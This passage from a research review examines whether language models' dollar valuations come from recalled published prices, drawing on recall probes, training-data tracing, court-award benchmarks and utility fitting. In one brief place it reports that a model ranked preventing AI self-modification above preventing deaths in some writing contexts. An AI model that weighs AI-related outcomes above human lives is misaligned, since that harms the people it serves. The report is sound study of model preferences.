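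Researchers should compare a model's dollar valuation with both the figure the model recalls and the published figure. Suppose a model wrongly reports that an agency values a death at $6 million, then gives $6 million as its own valuation. A researcher who checked only the agency's true figure would find no match and miss a clear case of a valuation that follows a remembered price.

### Published questionnaires

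Researchers often measure models' values and personality with questionnaires designed for people, and these are in the training text too. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, examined 21 models and four well-known questionnaires. In one test, they removed the most informative word from each item and asked the models to restore it. The models restored the word in 39% of items on average, and GPT-5 did so in 79%. In another test, the researchers gave only the questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item's text. The average model's answer was no closer to the real item than a general description of the trait would have been, but GPT-5's was considerably closer.

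Han and colleagues also asked models to choose responses that would produce a particular score. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, where random choices on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. This is weaker evidence of memorization than the missing-word test, because someone who has never seen the questionnaire can still work out which response to "I am talkative" makes a person look extraverted. It does show that a model could produce a chosen profile if something in the prompt called for one.

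The two questionnaires with the strongest signs of memorization, on personality and on personal values, are also among the most widely used. Models may also have memorized surveys of willingness to pay, because economists publish their wording and results together. A model given a well-known scenario about water quality might therefore recall the average answer. Han and colleagues did not test this, and rewording a scenario would not rule out recall, since GPT-4o recognized companies in text without names or dates.

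### Recall probes

A *recall probe* is a direct question about a published figure, used to test whether a model can reproduce it. For a VSL, the probe might be "What VSL does the Department of Transportation use for a base year of 2025?" Researchers should ask it in a separate conversation from the valuation question, because a figure that comes up could anchor the valuation.

The probe should let the model decline. Crane and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 3.5 always to give an estimate, and it supplied statistics for quarters up to 2027, about three years past its knowledge cutoff. Those answers were forecasts, and nothing in the format distinguished them from memories. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. Instead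 of recording just the chosen word, they read the probability of each option and defined recall strength as:

recall strength = P(up) + P(down)

A strength near 1 means the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, right or wrong. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by about 318%, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The average strength peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, a year of heavy news coverage. For 7,806 queries about 2024, which was after the model's cutoff, it never exceeded 0.0001.

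Reading these probabilities requires the model's weights or a commercial service that reports them. Without either, a researcher can repeat the probe many times and count how often each figure appears.

A model that fails to reproduce training data when prompted may still have memorized it. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) found that GPT-4 denied knowing the column names of a credit risk dataset when asked in an ordinary chat, but produced them when the prompt included examples from other datasets. They consider a positive result on their memorization tests strong evidence and a negative one inconclusive, because the right prompt might still extract the data.

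Bordt and colleagues also distinguish memorizing a dataset from learning its general pattern. On a dataset of California house prices, GPT-3.5 closely reproduced the correlations between columns but could not complete randomly chosen rows. A model could likewise have learned how large privacy settlements usually are without remembering any one of them. It would then fail every probe for a particular settlement, even though published prices had shaped its valuation. Bordt and colleagues prefer to detect memorization with values that nobody could guess from the pattern, such as numbers with many decimal places, and $53,088 is a good probe for the same reason.

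### Testing whether recall affects the answer

Even a successful probe shows only that the model can produce the figure when asked for it. Gao and colleagues designed a regression to find out whether recalled outcomes also enter answers to other questions. They had Llama 3.3 70B classify 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for a company's share price. They then predicted the next day's return from the classification, the recall strength for that company and day, and the product of the two:

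return = β₁ × classification + β₂ × recall + β₃ × (classification × recall) + error

β₃ should be zero if the model only interprets the headline, and positive if remembered returns influence its classification, because the classification would then look more accurate on days the model recalls. The estimates were 0.141 for β₁ and 0.162 for β₃, so one step up in the classification went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when recall strength was 0 and 0.303 points higher when it was 1. A similar test on earnings calls and later investment also gave a positive β₃, though with weaker statistical support.

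Gao and colleagues repeated the headline test on 2024 and found that β₃ was no longer significant, which they read as confirmation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recall strength was practically zero for every company in 2024, so the regression had almost no variation from which to estimate β₃. The classification on its own also predicted returns better in 2024 than in the earlier years, with a coefficient of 0.436 against 0.21, which would be unexpected if memory had supplied much of its earlier success. β₃ could also be positive because the days a model recalls well are often days of big news, when any reader may learn more about the return from a headline.

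The regression can be adapted to dollar valuations, although Gao and colleagues do not do so. A valuation has no later outcome to predict, so the published price takes its place. Across many goods, a researcher would estimate:

log V = a + b × log R + c × K + d × (K × log R) + error

V is the model's valuation, R is the published price, and K is the share of probes in which the model reproduces that price. A positive *d* means that valuations follow published prices more closely for goods whose prices the model recalls. With invented values of b = 0.3 and d = 0.5, doubling the published price goes with a valuation 23% higher when the model never recalls the price (2^0.3 = 1.23) and 74% higher when it always does (2^0.8 = 1.74). The goods would need to be similar in other ways, because well-known prices tend to belong to familiar harms, and a model's valuations of familiar harms might match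 institutions' figures without being based on them.

### Searching the training text

A few developers publish their training text, which allows a more direct check. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds passages in the open model OLMo's responses that also occur word for word in the model's training text of several trillion tokens. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool, SimpleTrace, which first finds the longest word-for-word match starting at each token of the response. It then keeps only the rarest matches, one for every 20 tokens, because common phrases turn up in many documents by chance. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents and records whether each one contains the whole response or only part of it.

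These tools work poorly on short answers. The phrase "$10 million" occurs in so many documents that a match doesn't identify the source, so the researcher also needs to search for the words around the number. A search for "$14.2 million" will miss "$14,200,000", and if the model blended two published figures to get its answer, the search will miss those too. According to the SimpleTrace paper, OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches, and the merged passage may not occur anywhere in the training text. An agency's name from one document and an amount from another could then appear to come from a single source.

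Counting how often prices appear in training text is probably more useful than tracing for testing whether frequent prices are easier to recall. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) counts how often word sequences occur in each model's training text and compares the probabilities based on those counts with the model's own. A researcher could do the same for each amount that follows "value of a statistical life". *Infini-gram mini* (2025) offers a public website for exact searches of very large text collections. For a closed commercial model, such a search can show that a price was available on the web, but not whether the developer trained on those pages.

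### Attributing an answer to documents

A matching document may not be the one that influenced the answer. *Training-data attribution* tries to estimate how the output would change if a given document had been absent from training. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would take too much computation, so researchers approximate. *Influence functions*, the best-known method, use the model's weights to estimate how giving one document slightly more or less emphasis in training would change the output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the generated text instead. It adjusts the model's weights to make that text more or less likely, then measures which training documents become easier or harder for the model to predict. Both methods require the weights and the candidate documents,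 so outside researchers usually cannot apply them to commercial models.

It is unclear how well attribution methods find the sources of facts. In the benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025), they beat keyword search on data altered so that shared words no longer revealed the sources. Retraining without the documents they picked also changed the model's factual answers the most. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search does better than attribution methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites earlier findings that influence scores depend largely on surface features of the text and do poorly at recovering factual content. It adds that evaluations on real training text have not checked whether the top-scoring documents contain the relevant information.

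Official prices are especially hard to trace to individual training documents because agency reports, news stories and law-firm newsletters all repeat the same VSL. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that redundant documents lower the accuracy of attribution. Removing any one copy would probably change nothing, so each could receive a low attribution score even if together they supplied the answer. A fair test would remove all the copies and retrain the model, which only its developer or a researcher working with a small open model could realistically do.

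## Comparing models' amounts with published amounts

Researchers can compare a model's dollar valuations with published ones without access to its weights or training text. If models recall a reference price for each item, their amounts should be close to a published figure. Different models should also give similar amounts, because developers train them on much the same web pages, books and official reports.

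If models simply recall published prices, their answers could still differ. Where several prices exist, as with EPA's $7.4 million and $10.7 million, models could recall different ones, and their answers would cluster around two or three amounts. Answers scattered over a wide range would be evidence against simple recall.

### Hotel rooms

The Hong Kong hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues gives recall a fair chance. They took the room features and price levels from a study that Masiero and colleagues published in 2015, which also reports the willingness to pay (WTP) of human guests. Three models made every choice twice, the second time with the two rooms in reverse order. Averaging the two runs gives these amounts in Hong Kong dollars:

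| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Beer and wine in the free mini bar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

Gemini's amount for the smartphone is within HK$5 of the human amount, but one such match among 18 comparisons is not surprising. Llama's amount for free cancellation is almost 12 times the human amount. The models' amounts also differ from each other, by a factor of two for the club and eight for the smartphone. Reusens and colleagues adjusted the human amounts for inflation and reached similar conclusions.

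The models agree much more closely on the ranking. Excluding the floor, which is priced per story, all three put the club first and free cancellation second, whereas the human guests in the published study put the view first and free cancellation last. Because the rankings differ, the models were probably not recalling the study's results. They may have learned their ranking from other travel writing, or it may have come from the prompt, which described the club at unusual length.

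Wording also had a large effect on the models' WTP for the harbor view. When Reusens and colleagues added a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to its description, Gemini's WTP almost doubled and the other two models' more than quadrupled. Some increase is reasonable because the sentence describes a better view, but a remembered price for a harbor view should not change fourfold.

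They also repeated the experiment with prices in US dollars. Most estimates were similar after conversion, although GPT-4o's amount for the club rose noticeably. A model that recalled separate Hong Kong and American prices would probably have shown larger differences. The similarity is only weak evidence against recall, because converting every price in the prompt preserves the trade-offs.

### Waiting, walking, hunger and pain

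*Cash or Comfort?* has no human benchmark, so it can test only whether models agree with each other. These are its six models' prices for four inconveniences:

| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Food 60 minutes late | Pain at half the tolerance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
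| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Among the six models, the highest price is 55 times the lowest for waiting, 14 times for walking and more than 500 times for late food. If all six had recalled the same hourly wage and applied it to the wait, their answers would have been much closer.

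Walking 5 km takes about an hour, so a model with a single hourly rate should price the walk and the wait similarly. Llama, DeepSeek and Claude roughly do, but Gemini's price for the walk is 13 times its price for the wait.

The language of the prompt changed some prices greatly. Llama's price for an hour's wait was €0.96 in English, €1.72 in Dutch and €6.14 in French, but in Chinese it rejected every offer up to €1,000. Texts in different languages may contain different prices, so recall could explain a moderate change, but it seems very unlikely that a published price for an hour's wait would explain the Chinese result.

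Some models also tended to refuse offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting amounts on either side. This looks like a reaction to the digits themselves rather than to a remembered price or the inconvenience.

Newer models' amounts still differ. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) offered five of these models between $1 and $25 for a 60-minute delay and varied only the user's country, across 193 countries. Average prices ranged from $6.30 (GLM-5.2) to $20.70 (Claude Haiku 4.5) for European users, and from $1.10 (GLM-5.2) to $16.50 (Mistral Large 3) for African users. The $25 limit may hide larger differences, since under one rewording Mistral Large 3 had a price of $25 for every country.

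Differences in mean income accounted for 84% of the variation between countries in GLM-5.2's prices for an hour's wait and 82% in DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but for less than 40% in the other three models'. GLM's and DeepSeek's training data are unlikely to have included a separate price for each country. More plausibly, the two models scale one price by income, perhaps because economists often value time by the earnings a person gives up. Such a model might recall a country's published average income but calculate the price of the wait.

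### Travel time

*Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) found what looks like a close match between GPT-4o and people in how they value driving time. The study reused a 2001 survey by Calfee and colleagues, in which people ranked 13 routes that differed in cost, duration and whether trucks were on the road. Yan and colleagues gave the same routes to GPT-4o and varied the traveler's income, sex, age, education and reason for the trip. As in the hotel study, they fitted weights to the answers, then divided the weight on time by the weight on cost.

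GPT-4o's value of an hour averaged $7.92, which is within the range of the human estimates, $6.02 to $10.56 after adjusting for inflation. The study covers only one model, so it cannot show whether other models would produce similar values.

The match depended on the costs in the survey. The original routes offer an average trade-off of $6.60 per hour saved, and Yan and colleagues also tested more expensive versions. Their regression results can be used to calculate the value of an hour for one kind of traveler, a woman in her twenties with a bachelor's degree who earns $25 an hour and is driving on business:

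- average trade-off of $6.60 an hour: exp(1.368 + 0.221 × ln 25) ≈ $8
- average trade-off of $29.10 an hour: exp(2.450 + 0.269 × ln 25) ≈ $28
- average trade-off of $48.50 an hour: exp(2.978 + 0.243 × ln 25) ≈ $43

GPT-4o values the same traveler's hour five times as highly when the routes cost more, which would not happen if it were recalling a fixed price. People's estimates also rise with the trade-offs in a survey, so GPT-4o may be imitating people well, but its $7.92 probably depends heavily on the prices that Calfee and colleagues chose in 2001.

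The average also hides a mismatch across incomes. When the traveler's wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, GPT-4o's value of time rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. These amounts are 45% and 18% of the respective wages, whereas the human estimates are between 14% and 26% of income.

Yan and colleagues note that the human estimates they used are lower than the value of travel time that the US Department of Transportation publishes. GPT-4o's valuations were therefore closer to the estimates from the survey whose routes it was ranking than to the official figure. In Alexander and Kling's water-quality survey, by contrast, the models' amounts were mostly well above the human averages.

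### Human-rights awards

An hour of hunger and a hotel smartphone have no well-known price, so they are a poor test of whether models recall famous figures. Court awards are a better test because courts publish the exact amounts. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) collected 14,575 judgments in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They asked models to predict the award for non-pecuniary damage, which covers suffering, distress and other non-financial harm.

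The test pool consists of the latest 2,897 judgments, from December 2021 to March 2026. The models received the facts of each case, the rights violated, the country, the year and some economic data. Pu and colleagues withheld the award, the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning about compensation.

| Method | Average error | Median error | Rank correlation with awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing €3,200, the training median | €11,006 | €3,200 | 0 |
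| CatBoost | €9,881 | €2,315 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | €25,438 | €4,800 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4, told to reason in steps | €16,266 | €5,000 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, told to reason in steps | €10,782 | €4,500 | 0.18 |

Pu and colleagues trained CatBoost, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on the earlier judgments. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method put the cases in exactly the right order from smallest to largest award, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the real one.

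When given no examples, GPT-5.4 had an average error more than twice that of a constant guess. A few very large errors explain much of this, as its median error was only €4,800. It also ordered the amounts poorly, with a rank correlation less than half of CatBoost's.

GPT-5.4 gave the exact award in 200 cases. It almost never predicted zero, so nearly all of these were positive awards, about a tenth of the 1,944 positive awards in the test pool. GPT-5.4 may have recalled some of them, but the court and models both often choose round amounts, so some matches could be chance. If the court and a model each chose independently and evenly among ten round amounts, they would agree a tenth of the time.

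#### Why the models did not reproduce the awards

The court publishes no formula or schedule for these awards. It decides each one on what it calls an equitable basis and doesn't have to explain the exact figure. Unlike the value of a statistical life (VSL), the awards therefore have no general price for a model to learn, so it would have to remember thousands of separate amounts. Most of those amounts probably appear in far fewer documents than an official VSL does.

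The prompts gave the models little help in recalling an award. A model would have had to recognize the case from its facts and then remember a sum from another part of the judgment. When Pu and colleagues told models to reason in steps, they also told them not to use awards remembered from named cases. As with instructions to ignore later data, the answers cannot show whether the models followed this one.

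About a third of the awards in the test pool are zero, often for reasons unrelated to how serious the violation was. Across the dataset, the court considered its finding of a violation sufficient in 58% of the zero awards, and the applicant had made no claim in another 36%. Those reasons appear in the text that Pu and colleagues withheld from the models. In a separate test, they gave two models the claims and the court's reasoning, which halved the average error, partly because a claimed sum can act as an anchor.

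Pu and colleagues report no test of whether the language models had memorized the judgments. According to their appendix, they kept awards out of the prompts and removed case numbers from CatBoost's data so that it could not memorize individual cases. Neither step shows whether GPT-5.4's training data included the judgments. To test for memorization, researchers could ask GPT-5.4 for the award in each named case, or compare its errors on judgments from before and after its knowledge cutoff. The benchmark shows that GPT-5.4 did not reproduce most awards, but without such a test, researchers cannot rule out that it could have recalled more of them.

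#### Sums multiplied by the number of applicants

Two of the largest errors came from Qwen3.5-Plus, in cases with many applicants:

- 90 applicants: the court awarded €12,500 in total, and the model predicted €450,000, or €5,000 each
- 195 applicants: the court awarded €7,500 in total, and the model predicted €1,500,000, or about €7,700 each

Pu and colleagues explain that the model treated the award as a sum per person, while the court had set one amount for the whole case. The second error alone would add about €515 to a method's average error over the test pool.

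The amounts per person are not absurd, since the median positive award in the training data is €5,000. Qwen3.5-Plus may have estimated the court's usual award reasonably well and applied it to the wrong unit. In the second case, where its prediction was 200 times too high, it could even have recalled the correct €7,500 and multiplied it by 195, which gives €1,462,500, or about €1.5 million. There is no evidence that it did so.

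### Agency and market prices

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked models for a value of a statistical life and compared the answers with the official figures. Abdel Haq and colleagues come closest, but they compare models with human choices. It is less certain that no one has compared models' valuations of privacy losses with fines, settlements or data brokers' prices.

The closest comparison with official and market prices is for carbon dioxide. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, asked 31 models in German how many euros emitting one ton should cost, and what it costs society economically. For comparison, the German Environment Agency, where two of the researchers work, puts the climate damage of a ton emitted in 2024 at €300. In the European Union's emissions trading system, permits for one ton sold at auction for an average of €73.43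 in 2025.

Most models answered between €50 and €200, well below the agency's figure. Eleven gave amounts of up to €100, which Kunkel and colleagues consider roughly in line with permit prices. Those models could have recalled a permit price, combined several published carbon prices, or picked a moderate round number. The range of €50 to €200 is too wide to identify a source.

A recall probe would make this comparison more informative. If models that can recall the agency's €300 figure also give higher valuations than models that can't, recall becomes a more likely explanation, though the two groups might differ in other ways too.

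Kunkel and colleagues also asked models how much they would invest to preserve ecosystems. The same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for billions or trillions. A model that had recalled a total and converted it correctly would give the same amount in either unit. The researchers warn against reading much into the answers to their money questions, because the models may have misunderstood the questions or handled large numbers badly.

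### How much a match or mismatch shows

How strongly a match supports recall depends on how often it would occur without recall. In terms of odds:

odds of recall after a match = odds before × P(match | recall) / P(match | no recall)

In an invented example, recall and no recall start out equally likely. A model that recalls the published price gives an amount within the chosen margin of it 60% of the time, since it sometimes blends figures or recalls them incorrectly. A model that doesn't recall the price does so 10% of the time. A match therefore multiplies the odds of recall by 0.6/0.1 = 6, which raises the probability from 50% to 86%, while a mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44, which lowers the probability to 31%.

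Now suppose the published price is a popular round number that 40% of models would give without recalling it. A match then multiplies the odds of recall by only 1.5, raising its probability to 60%. Matches without recall are likely with WTP. *LLM-SAA* (2026) compared model-generated WTP for a product with real survey answers and found that both clustered on numbers ending in 0 or 5.

Amounts can also match because they were produced by the same method. GPT-4o's value of travel time agreed with the human value when both came from the same list of routes and costs. Two models that scale a payment by income would agree with each other, and perhaps with an official figure that uses the same rule, even if neither had memorized a price.

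A mismatch may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong published price. A model that recalled the €73 permit price would not match the agency's €300, and its answer would differ from that of a model that recalled the €300, even though both had recalled published prices. A model can also change a recalled price before answering, by converting it to another currency, adjusting it for income or multiplying it by the number of people. In choice experiments like the hotel study, a price that the model can recall may have no effect on its choices.

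## Separating the order of values from the money scale

The three models in the Hong Kong hotel study ranked room features in roughly the same order of importance, but their prices for a smartphone differed by a factor of eight. Psychologists found in the 1990s that people also agree much more on how to rank public issues than on what dollar values to give them.

### Dollar answers from people

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people who put a dollar amount on a public issue are mostly expressing how strongly they feel about it. They were criticizing *contingent valuation*, a survey method in which economists ask people what they would pay for a public good, such as a clean lake, and treat the answers like a consumer's preferences. They describe any response to an issue as a sum of three parts:

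X = A + S + e

X is the response, A is the person's underlying feeling for or against the issue, S is whatever affects only that type of response, and e is error. If A accounts for most of the differences between issues, people should rank the issues in much the same order whether they answer in dollars or on a rating scale.

Kahneman and Ritov had tested this with 37 public issues, many of them environmental. Each appeared as a short headline with a proposed remedy, such as a program to protect the peregrine falcon from pollution. The 1,441 participants, visitors to a San Francisco science museum, each gave only one kind of response. Some stated their willingness to pay (WTP), while others rated their political support for the remedy, the importance of the problem or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The ranking by average WTP correlated at 0.84 with the ranking by support,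 0.76 with importance and 0.84 with satisfaction. The researchers estimated the reliability of the WTP ranking itself at 0.87, so the support and satisfaction rankings agreed with it almost as well as a second set of dollar answers would have.

Mock jurors gave similar results. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein wrote 28 cases in which a company's product had injured someone, and showed them to 899 adults eligible for jury service. Separate groups rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, rated how severely the company should be punished, or set *punitive damages*, money meant to punish the company beyond compensating the victim. The ranking of cases by median award correlated at 0.80 with the outrage ranking and 0.92 with the punishment ranking.

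The awards also show that S can include the effect of company size. Participants set higher damages against larger companies, although company size had no effect on their ratings of outrage or punishment. That makes sense, since a payment that would ruin a small firm may barely affect a large one. A price that a language model recalls would also belong to S, because it affects dollar amounts but should not change ratings or choices that don't involve money.

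#### Why dollar amounts vary more than ratings

These high correlations are between averages across dozens of people. Individual dollar answers vary so much that the issue or case explains very little of the variation, unless the researcher first converts each person's answers to ranks:

| Response | Variation explained by the issue or case | After converting to ranks |
|---|---|---|
| WTP, 37 issues | 4% | 23% |
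| Three ratings of the same issues | 8% to 16% | 26% to 28% |
| Punitive damages, 28 cases | 6% | 51% |
| Outrage rating | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment rating | 49% | 58% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the difference with experiments on loudness. A researcher can play a tone, assign it a number such as 10, called the *modulus*, and ask listeners to number other tones in proportion to their loudness. Without a modulus, each listener picks a starting point, and some use high numbers for every tone, which isn't taken as evidence that they hear the tones as louder. Dollar questions also lack a modulus, and dollar amounts have no upper limit.

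Suppose one juror awards $10,000, $50,000 and $200,000 in three cases, and another awards $500,000, $2.5 million and $10 million. The jurors agree on the order of the cases and on their ratios, but the second juror's money scale is 50 times as high. Converting each juror's awards to ranks removes this difference. Taking logarithms turns it into a constant gap and reduces the influence of a few very large awards. In the real data, taking logarithms raised the share of the variation in awards explained by the case from 6% to 42%, and the share of the variation in willingness to pay (WTP) explained by the issue from 4% to 8%.

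Dollar awards remain unreliable when averaged over a small group. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein simulated juries of 12 from their data and estimated the reliability of the resulting awards at 0.42, compared with 0.89 for groups of about 107.

Differences in money scale could still be meaningful if people who use higher scales are richer or care more. Kahneman and colleagues report that the scale usually correlates weakly or not at all with wealth or concern, that people state higher amounts than they pay, and that an arbitrary number in the question can change the answer. They concede that nobody yet had the data to measure how much of the variation in scale is arbitrary.

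#### Prices and choices in a different order

People's rankings also depend on what they are comparing. Participants who judged a single case awarded a median of $5 million for a business fraud and $2 million for a child's injury from a faulty safety cap. Those who judged both cases together awarded a median of $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. Kahneman and Ritov found a similar reversal between pricing and choosing. They paired environmental issues with public health issues, and 41% of the people who stated different amounts for the two would pay more for the health issue. When other participants had to choose which of the two programs to keep, 66% of the choices favored health.

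If a model's dollar amounts rank two harms differently than its choices do, it may therefore be behaving much as people do, perhaps because it learned from what they wrote. The mismatch alone doesn't show that the model recalled a price.

#### The reply from contingent valuation

Kahneman and colleagues also report how economists defend contingent valuation. Some blame odd results on badly designed surveys. Others say standard economics can explain them, because people have limited incomes and may accept one public good as a substitute for another. The economist Michael Hanemann points out that a yes-or-no question about a tax resembles a real referendum, and that surveys of voting intentions often predict votes fairly well.

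Kahneman and colleagues answer that this justifies predicting only a referendum with the same wording and context. Their objection seems right for dollar valuations of a good in general, because a survey can predict one vote accurately without having measured a value that would hold for a differently worded ballot.

They propose setting the ranking and the money scale separately. Experts and officials would first agree on dollar values for a few standard cases of environmental damage. The public would then compare each new case with these standard cases, without naming an amount. In Hypothesis 2, a language model similarly combines its own ranking with a money scale from elsewhere.

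### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

A researcher can measure how a language model ranks outcomes without mentioning money, by asking which of two outcomes it prefers. *Utility Engineering* used this method with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." Some of the outcomes were sums of money, but the method works without them. The models answered only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders.

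They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the language model prefers outcome x to outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. As an invented example, suppose x has an average of 1.0, the other outcome has an average of 0.4, and σ² = 0.18 for both. The distance is then (1.0 − 0.4)/√(0.18 + 0.18) = 1, so the model should choose x 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best reproduce all the recorded choices.

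These utilities have no natural unit. Adding 5 to every average, or doubling every average and spread, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The fit therefore gives an order and relative distances, but no dollar amounts.

The choices of capable models fitted this description well. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The utilities of more capable models were also more similar to one another. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data explains this similarity. If so, the ordering itself is partly a product of the training text.

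#### From utilities to exchange rates

The logarithmic curves that *Utility Engineering* uses to calculate exchange rates have this form:

utility of N units = s × ln N + h

Here s is how fast utility rises with quantity, and h is the utility of one unit. The exchange rate is the N at which the curve for one good reaches the utility of one unit of the other. If both goods have the same s, then:

N = exp((h₂ − h₁) / s)

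With invented values of s = 0.5, h₁ = 1.00 and h₂ = 2.15, one unit of the second good is worth exp(1.15/0.5) ≈ 10 units of the first. If a change of wording lowers h₂ to 1.65, the second good still ranks above the first, but the exchange rate falls to exp(0.65/0.5) ≈ 3.7. Moderate changes in utility can therefore produce large changes in an exchange rate without changing the order. The same applies when one good is money, so a dollar amount computed this way is much more sensitive to such changes than the ranking is.

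By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. Its utilities stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors or changed the labels "A" and "B". This is good evidence for the ordering but weaker evidence for the figure of 10, because two sets of utilities can be highly correlated and still imply quite different exchange rates.

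### A life or $30

An online discussion of the study began with a critic's rerun of some of its experiments, using the released code. In one question, GPT-4o-mini assigned a 68% probability to receiving $30 over saving a person from a terminal illness, which appeared to put a shockingly low price on a life. The explanation it generated when prompted described the money as a tangible benefit and the other option as lacking context.

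The critic didn't conclude that the model would let someone die for $30. The model was asked which state of the world it prefers, and it may have read the options as two pieces of news, without assuming that taking the money meant the person would die. When the critic made that consequence explicit, GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order. Even with the original wording, reversing the options made the model choose the life almost every time, so the probability of choosing the money averaged only about 34% across the two orders.

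The study's lead researcher replied that GPT-4o-mini always chose the life when he tried the prompt. He added that the models ranked nearly all the sums of money at the bottom, below the lives, so the sums had little effect on the exchange rates between lives. The prompts were meant to compare what two pieces of news imply about the world. He also said the study averages over both orders of the options because a model that is indifferent but has to choose may pick the same position every time.

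When the critic reran the question, the result was sometimes about 60% for the money and sometimes about 90% for the life. The critic also agreed that the sums of money ranked last, and said the $30 was only meant as an illustration. The $30 figure is weak evidence of what GPT-4o-mini would pay to save a life, and it doesn't look like a recalled value of a statistical life (VSL).

The critic found that spelling out who would die under each option reduced GPT-4o's exchange rates from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The model still ranked Nigerian lives above Japanese lives and Japanese lives above American ones, but the differences were much smaller. The lead researcher accepted that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering also brought exchange rates much closer to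 one for one.

### The same choice in an essay, a news article or a post

People rarely ask a model to compare two outcomes outside of some other task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the surrounding task affects the answer. Five models made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in seven world regions, gains and debts from $1 to $100 million, animals saved and a nuclear war. Each model made 122,500 choices and could reason briefly before each one.

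The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The correlation is high partly because some comparisons are obvious, such as ranking saving a life above nuclear war. When only outcomes about human life were compared, the average correlation was 0.88, and it fell to 0.71 for the two contexts that disagreed most in each model. About 61% of all outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

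Some of these changes matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

Relative values changed more across the five contexts. Trhlik and colleagues divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each context. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. For a life compared with $1 million or $100 million, it was 1.89 times the smallest, which they describe as a near doubling of the money equivalent of a life.

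A ratio of utilities equals a ratio of dollar amounts only if utility rises in proportion to money. On the logarithmic curves in *Utility Engineering*, a 1.89-fold change in the ratio could mean a much larger change in dollars. But comparing the largest of five values with the smallest exaggerates the typical change. For the median pair, the average change between two contexts was 1.55-fold.

Ordinary noise probably doesn't explain the changes. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Changing the context altered its choices significantly in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the setting that controls randomness.

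Trhlik and colleagues don't claim to know whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects. Recall could also play a part, since a news article and a Reddit post may lead the model to recall different published prices, but the study did not test for this. Leaving out the task doesn't reveal a truer value either. Answers given without a task differed more from the rest than answers in any other context except the Reddit post.

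### Fitted preferences and behavior

A utility can predict a model's choices in a questionnaire very well and still fail to predict the model's behavior elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use the preferred outcomes as rewards. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

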